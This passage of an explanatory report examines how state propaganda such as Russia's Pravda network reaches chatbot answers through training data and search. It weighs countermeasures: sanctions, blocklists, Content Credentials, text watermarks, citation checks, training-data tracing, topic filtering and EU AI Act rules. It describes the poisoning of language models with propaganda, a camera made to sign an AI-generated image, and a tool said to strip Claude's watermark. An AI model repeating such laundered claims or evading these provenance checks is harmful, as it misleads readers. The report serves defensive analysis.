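These methods don't work when a state only publishes web pages. TigerWeb doesn't need a ChatGPT account for its articles to turn up in ChatGPT's answers. An AI company can record which pages its search tool fetches, and how often, but those records don't show who pays for the pages. Finding that out requires an investigation like VIGINUM's.

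### Bans, sanctions and blocklists

Once a company knows who is behind an account, it can ban the user, but the ban may not last. OpenAI found the operators of Stop News using its models again a year after it exposed the operation.

Governments can impose sanctions, which can make an operation more expensive but don't take its websites offline. EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, says the July 2025 measures freeze the targets' assets, forbid anyone to give them money or economic resources, and ban the individuals among them from entering the EU. The list then had 62 names. By 2026 it had 88, according to Euromaidan Press' *EU’s hybrid threats sanctions list grows to 88 names*.

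Developers also can't use a sanctions list to work out which sites to block. The EU's entry for TigerWeb, reproduced in the searchable database OpenSanctions, gives only the company's own website and none of the Pravda addresses. VIGINUM's report is more useful because it lists the sites the agency found, but such lists go out of date quickly. In November 2018, TigerWeb registered 30 sites within a few minutes.

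Blocking sites may also do less than developers hope. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Both models repeated the claims in about 70 per cent of answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of those answers, and Mistral in 20 per cent.

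The group then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show any effect. The claims may have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list, such as news outlets that quoted Russia's defence ministry.

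NewsGuard, which sells data for this purpose, reports a better result. In its *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, leading chatbots repeated false claims 20 per cent of the time, while a model using the company's data repeated none. But NewsGuard also keeps a catalogue of false claims, and if the claims in the test were already in it, the result is weak evidence of how the filters would handle new ones.

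A developer can block a site from searches on the day someone exposes it, but has to know about the site before training starts to keep it out of the training data.

### Whether EU sanctions reach chatbots

The EU has banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member countries, including online, since March 2022. The ban is older than ChatGPT, and it isn't clear whether a chatbot that summarises and links to an RT article is helping to broadcast it. Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission to clarify this in October 2025.

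In practice, the ban has not kept sanctioned outlets out of chatbots' answers. Researchers for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit opened new accounts and, when asking questions in Spanish, French, German or Italian, connected through the matching country. Many of the Russian sources the chatbots cited were under EU sanctions. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer loaded questions, so companies can choose to reduce the problem.

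The Foundation to Battle Injustice, Prigozhin's sham human rights group, is under the same kind of sanctions as TigerWeb. A chatbot that cites the foundation gives it publicity but no money, so the citation probably doesn't break the rule against providing funds. A year after the EU sanctioned the foundation, all five models in the Demos study cited it favourably.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, could be more useful because it could cover the foundation's claims even if quoting them doesn't violate sanctions. It requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate. Maristany de las Casas noted that ChatGPT was close to that number.

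### Where attribution doesn't help

Outlets such as RT and China's CGTN publish much state propaganda under their own names, so no one has to uncover its source. State Media Monitor, a public database, classifies outlets by who funds them, who owns or governs them and who controls what they publish. A developer could use it to label or filter state-controlled media without investigating each outlet. The classification requires judgement, as the recent dispute over how to treat Voice of America's parent agency shows.

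But a database of outlets can't track text that other sites have copied. It would miss most of the Chinese pages that Waight and colleagues matched to state media, since only 12 per cent came from known government or news sites. An investigation wouldn't help much either, because a company whose website repeats party phrases may have no secret sponsor.

Exposing a network can put pressure on the government behind it, as the American exposure of the AIDS story seems to have done. But it may also bring the network more links, since journalists and researchers who write about a site often link to it, and search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

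The evidence that exposure has helped the Pravda network is weak. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's review of citations shows that some sceptical writers link to the network's articles, but not that exposure increased the number of links. DFRLab found that Common Crawl began copying many more of the English site's pages in November 2024, probably because its software had started rating the site as more valuable. The increase came nine months after VIGINUM's report and three months before the American Sunlight Project's, so neither is an obvious cause.

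Investigators can easily avoid the risk by putting brackets around the dot in each site's address, as VIGINUM and DFRLab do, so that the address doesn't work as a link.

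## Tracing and labelling what an AI answer rests on

After investigators link a website to a government, someone still has to tell the people who read chatbot answers that draw on it. Several tools and laws aim to show where digital content comes from, which can mean either whether an AI system made it or where its claims originated. Most of the tools, and nearly all of the law, deal only with whether AI made it.

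Whether an AI answer launders propaganda depends on where its claims originated. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether Ukraine's president bought a yacht knows that an AI system wrote the answer, but not that the story came from a Russian influence operation. If RT's staff write a false story themselves, a tool that detects AI-written text won't flag it.

### Content Credentials

A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's history. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It covers images, video, audio and documents. In October 2023, the Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera to support it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Some AI image generators now attach credentials too.

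C2PA describes a process that works roughly like this for a news photograph:

1. The camera records when, where and how it made the picture. Editing software can add later changes, and an AI generator would record that it had made the image.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that other devices don't have.
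4. The signed record usually travels inside the image file.
5. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also uses a matching public key to check the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, the viewer sees a badge.

A valid result shows which device or program signed the record, and that nobody has since altered the protected parts of the file. C2PA says a valid result doesn't show whether the content is true. The core standard also leaves the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions, so a credential can identify the camera without identifying the government that employed the photographer.

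### A false claim with a valid credential

Suppose a photographer uses such a camera to photograph the Kyiv monastery that Russia shelled in June 2026, and a pro-Kremlin website publishes the file with a caption blaming Ukraine. A reader who checks the picture's credential gets a valid result, because the hash matches, the signature is genuine, and the date and place are right. The check doesn't cover the false claim, because the caption isn't part of the file.

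Putting the claim inside the file wouldn't help. The website could sign a video in which a presenter blames Ukraine, and the credential would show that the video was unaltered, but not that the presenter was right. Readers would learn something from the signature of a broadcaster they recognised, but very little from that of an invented newspaper such as the "Boston Times". The 1952 report on germ warfare would have passed the same kind of check, since all six scientists really had signed it.

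The record can also be false. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

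The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The standard had allowed the phone to leave the location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Engineers can fix these faults, and the Pixel 10 Pro and a January 2026 version of the standard include some of the team's suggestions. Such fixes would not help with the monastery caption, because the credential there works as intended.

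### Lost records and copied text

Content Credentials are voluntary and easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads among the things that remove them. Readers can therefore infer little about a file from a missing credential. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people could treat a missing record as suspicious only if provenance tools covered all content, whether or not AI made it.

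One remedy is to hide a mark in the image that points to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends using such a mark together with the attached record, because the mark survives more changes than the record. A fingerprint, a compact description of how a file looks or sounds, can also help to find the stored copy.

Neither remedy helps much with text. A signed PDF can carry a credential, but the credential is lost when somebody copies a paragraph into a web page. Changing one word also changes the hash. The Pravda network translates articles before it republishes them, and a chatbot generates new sentences from its source material, so nothing in the answer would match the original record.

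Content Credentials could be more useful against impersonation, such as the fake *Le Point* video that misled Meta AI. If *Le Point* signed all its videos and chatbots checked for the signature, an unsigned video in its name would be suspect. This would protect one part of retrieval, and only for publishers that sign consistently. There is no public evidence yet that credentials have kept state propaganda out of chatbots' answers.

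### Watermarks in images and text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to an AI system's output. In an image, the pattern is made of small pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* says Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, is designed to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. OpenAI arranged to use it for images in May 2026.

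To watermark text, the developer has to influence the choice of words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and several tokens are often about equally suitable. In a simple scheme, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens at each step into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and slightly favours the green ones. A detector with the key can then count the green tokens, although the reader notices nothing.

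Ordinary text would be about half green. For a passage of *n* tokens with *g* green ones, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text that long would have at least that many. If 13 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same, but z is only about 1.3, and about 13 per cent of ordinary passages that long would have at least that many. Short answers are therefore hard to identify.

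Information Age reports that Claude's text watermark will be a version of SynthID, which uses a more elaborate method of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the mark may disappear if the text is heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing. The mark may also appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. OpenAI's tests also found that editing can weaken its watermark, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). A developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's mark, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre.

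Watermarks in AI-generated text could help search companies and AI developers recognise sites like DC Weekly, which filled its pages with AI-rewritten articles. But an operator can avoid watermarks by running an open-weight model that doesn't add them. Watermarks also wouldn't help identify Chinese newspaper scripts or any RT stories that people wrote.

If somebody copied a chatbot's version of an RT story onto another website, the watermark would show that the chatbot wrote it, but not that the story came from RT. The experiments with AI labels showed that readers find a message about as persuasive even when they know AI wrote it.

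### Whether citations support the answer

A citation shows where a claim came from only if the cited page contains the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested whether cited pages support the summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending American searches and collected 7,583 summaries. Software split the summaries into separate factual claims, and an AI model compared 98,020 of these claims with the text of the cited pages.

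The cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims. For 7.0 per cent of claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. For 2.7 per cent, a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4 per cent, the cited pages disagreed with one another. An AI model made these judgements, and people who rechecked 100 of them agreed with 98.

The one-in-nine figure is probably too high. The team did not read cited pages on social media sites such as YouTube and Facebook. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the team's software read the cited pages.

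Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes combine several pages, but that explains little because the team compared each claim with all the pages the summary cited. Google also said it runs related searches in the background, so some claims may have come from pages it didn't cite, and readers would have no way to trace those claims.

The summaries did better on politics, where about 6 per cent of claims lacked support. Google showed them for only 7.5 per cent of political searches, perhaps out of caution.

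In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, researchers could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements in Google's summaries against a cited source. The others had no citation, or the researchers couldn't recover a cited page that might have supported them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

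A claim can also have an accurate citation and still be propaganda. If a chatbot accurately repeats an article from Allyvia, one of the websites Israel paid for, and links to it, the claim would count as supported in a test like the one Xu and colleagues used. They found little relation between a source's credibility and how faithfully the summary reported it. Better summarising would therefore not remove propaganda, and might reproduce it more exactly.

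Citations also help only readers who use them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Google's summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 per cent. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and summarise them again. His advice comes from experience rather than a controlled test, but it takes little effort to try.

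### Labels on state-controlled outlets

A link to an unfamiliar website would be more useful if the chatbot named the government behind the site. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter introduced similar labels for state-funded or state-controlled outlets between 2018 and 2020, though Twitter removed its labels in 2023.

A chatbot could label state media automatically. NPR found state media among the chatbots' sources by comparing the links with State Media Monitor and several other databases, including lists of Russian-affiliated sites from the French government and two private firms. A developer could run that comparison before showing an answer and print, for example, "controlled by the Russian government" beside the link. ChatGPT's answer about the Taiwanese petition shows that a chatbot can already give such a label in its own words, at least sometimes.

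Indirect evidence suggests that such labels would make readers more cautious. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, only the warnings that named a party made ChatGPT less persuasive, and a label that names a government is similarly specific. But those warnings concerned the chatbot, and readers may react differently to a label on one of its sources.

Labels would help when a model retrieves text from known outlets, but not when it retrieves untraced copies from other sites. They also can't be attached to a claim that a model learned in training and repeats without a link.

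### Matching an answer to training documents

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMoTrace to help trace claims that a model learned in training. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, the tool searches trillions of tokens of that data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches, highlights them in the answer, and shows the documents that contain them.

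OLMoTrace offers some help in tracing propaganda that enters through training data. If OLMo repeated a distinctive sentence from an RT article, the tool could show the user that article. However, a match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document. The model might have learned it from a translation, or put together a common phrase by itself. A paraphrase may produce no match.

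The tool would also struggle with official Chinese phrases. Many unrelated sites repeat them, so a user might see a machine manufacturer's website and never learn that the party wrote the phrase. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run such a search for ChatGPT or Claude, because their training data is secret.

### What TildeOpen left out

Developers can also remove propaganda before training. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, tried this with TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains that Tilde did so because Russian state-controlled media spread propaganda across the web, and that propaganda then reaches language models.

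They first used blocklists to remove websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, such as those that Latvia's media regulator restricts. The remaining Russian text contained what they describe as "strong anti-Western pro-Russian sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda". So they sorted it with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and treats each document as a mixture of those topics.

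This gave them 200 clusters of documents. They deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

One objection is that filtering by topic is an editorial choice, because the filter removes documents based on their subject, not their accuracy or author. An exiled Russian journalist's report on the killings in Bucha uses many of the same words as a Kremlin article that denies them, so the filter could easily delete both. It could also delete Russian-language pages by gay rights groups, which the Russian government has tried to silence. Bergmanis and colleagues describe this topic filter only for Russian, so one-sided accounts in other languages could remain.

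Keeping every page would also be an editorial choice, since it favours whoever publishes the most. Tilde at least explained what it removed, and customers who disagree can choose another model. The company could have made a stronger case for its filter by checking a sample of the deleted documents and reporting how many were propaganda.

It isn't clear how well the filter works. The developers tested the base model on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, so good scores don't show that its answers about the war improved. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the deleted documents and one without, and ask both the same questions in Russian. Waight and colleagues' similar experiment with scripted Chinese news makes it plausible that removing propaganda helps, but doesn't show how much removing 5 per cent of the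 Russian documents would help.

Filtering can only keep propaganda out of the training data. If a developer connected TildeOpen to a search engine, the model could still retrieve a Pravda article published that morning.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Organisations that publish such material must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

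These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but that extension has now ended.

The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not delay the duties on these models. ComplianceHub.wiki gives the dates for older models.

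| Duty under the AI Act | New systems or models | Those already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Summary of training content | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |

A voluntary code of practice, summarised by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), explains how to comply with the marking and labelling rules. Where a file format allows, providers should attach signed metadata as well as a watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens is exempt. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually for free. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

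Anthropic promised that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August would mark their text from the first day. OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU on 5 October, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says access to the detector will start with researchers. Ordinary readers may therefore have to wait before they can check a suspicious article for ChatGPT's mark.

These rules do little against laundering because they concern how somebody produced a text, not who first made the claim. The European Commission explains that publishers also don't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A state newspaper whose editor approves every article could use this exception. The exception is reasonable for ordinary newspapers that use AI to help with writing, but it means an article without an AI label may still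 be AI-written propaganda.

The summaries of training content are more relevant. The Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content collected from each, which could reveal heavy use of a state outlet's website. But a small front site might fall below the cut-off, and official phrases copied onto a company's website would count towards the company's domain. The summaries also don't link an answer to a particular page.

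China has had comparable labelling rules since September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the service provider. Online platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden labels. These rules, too, are about who produced the content. If DeepSeek repeats the Communist Party's position on Taiwan, a label can correctly identify the text as AI-generated without showing that the position is the party's.
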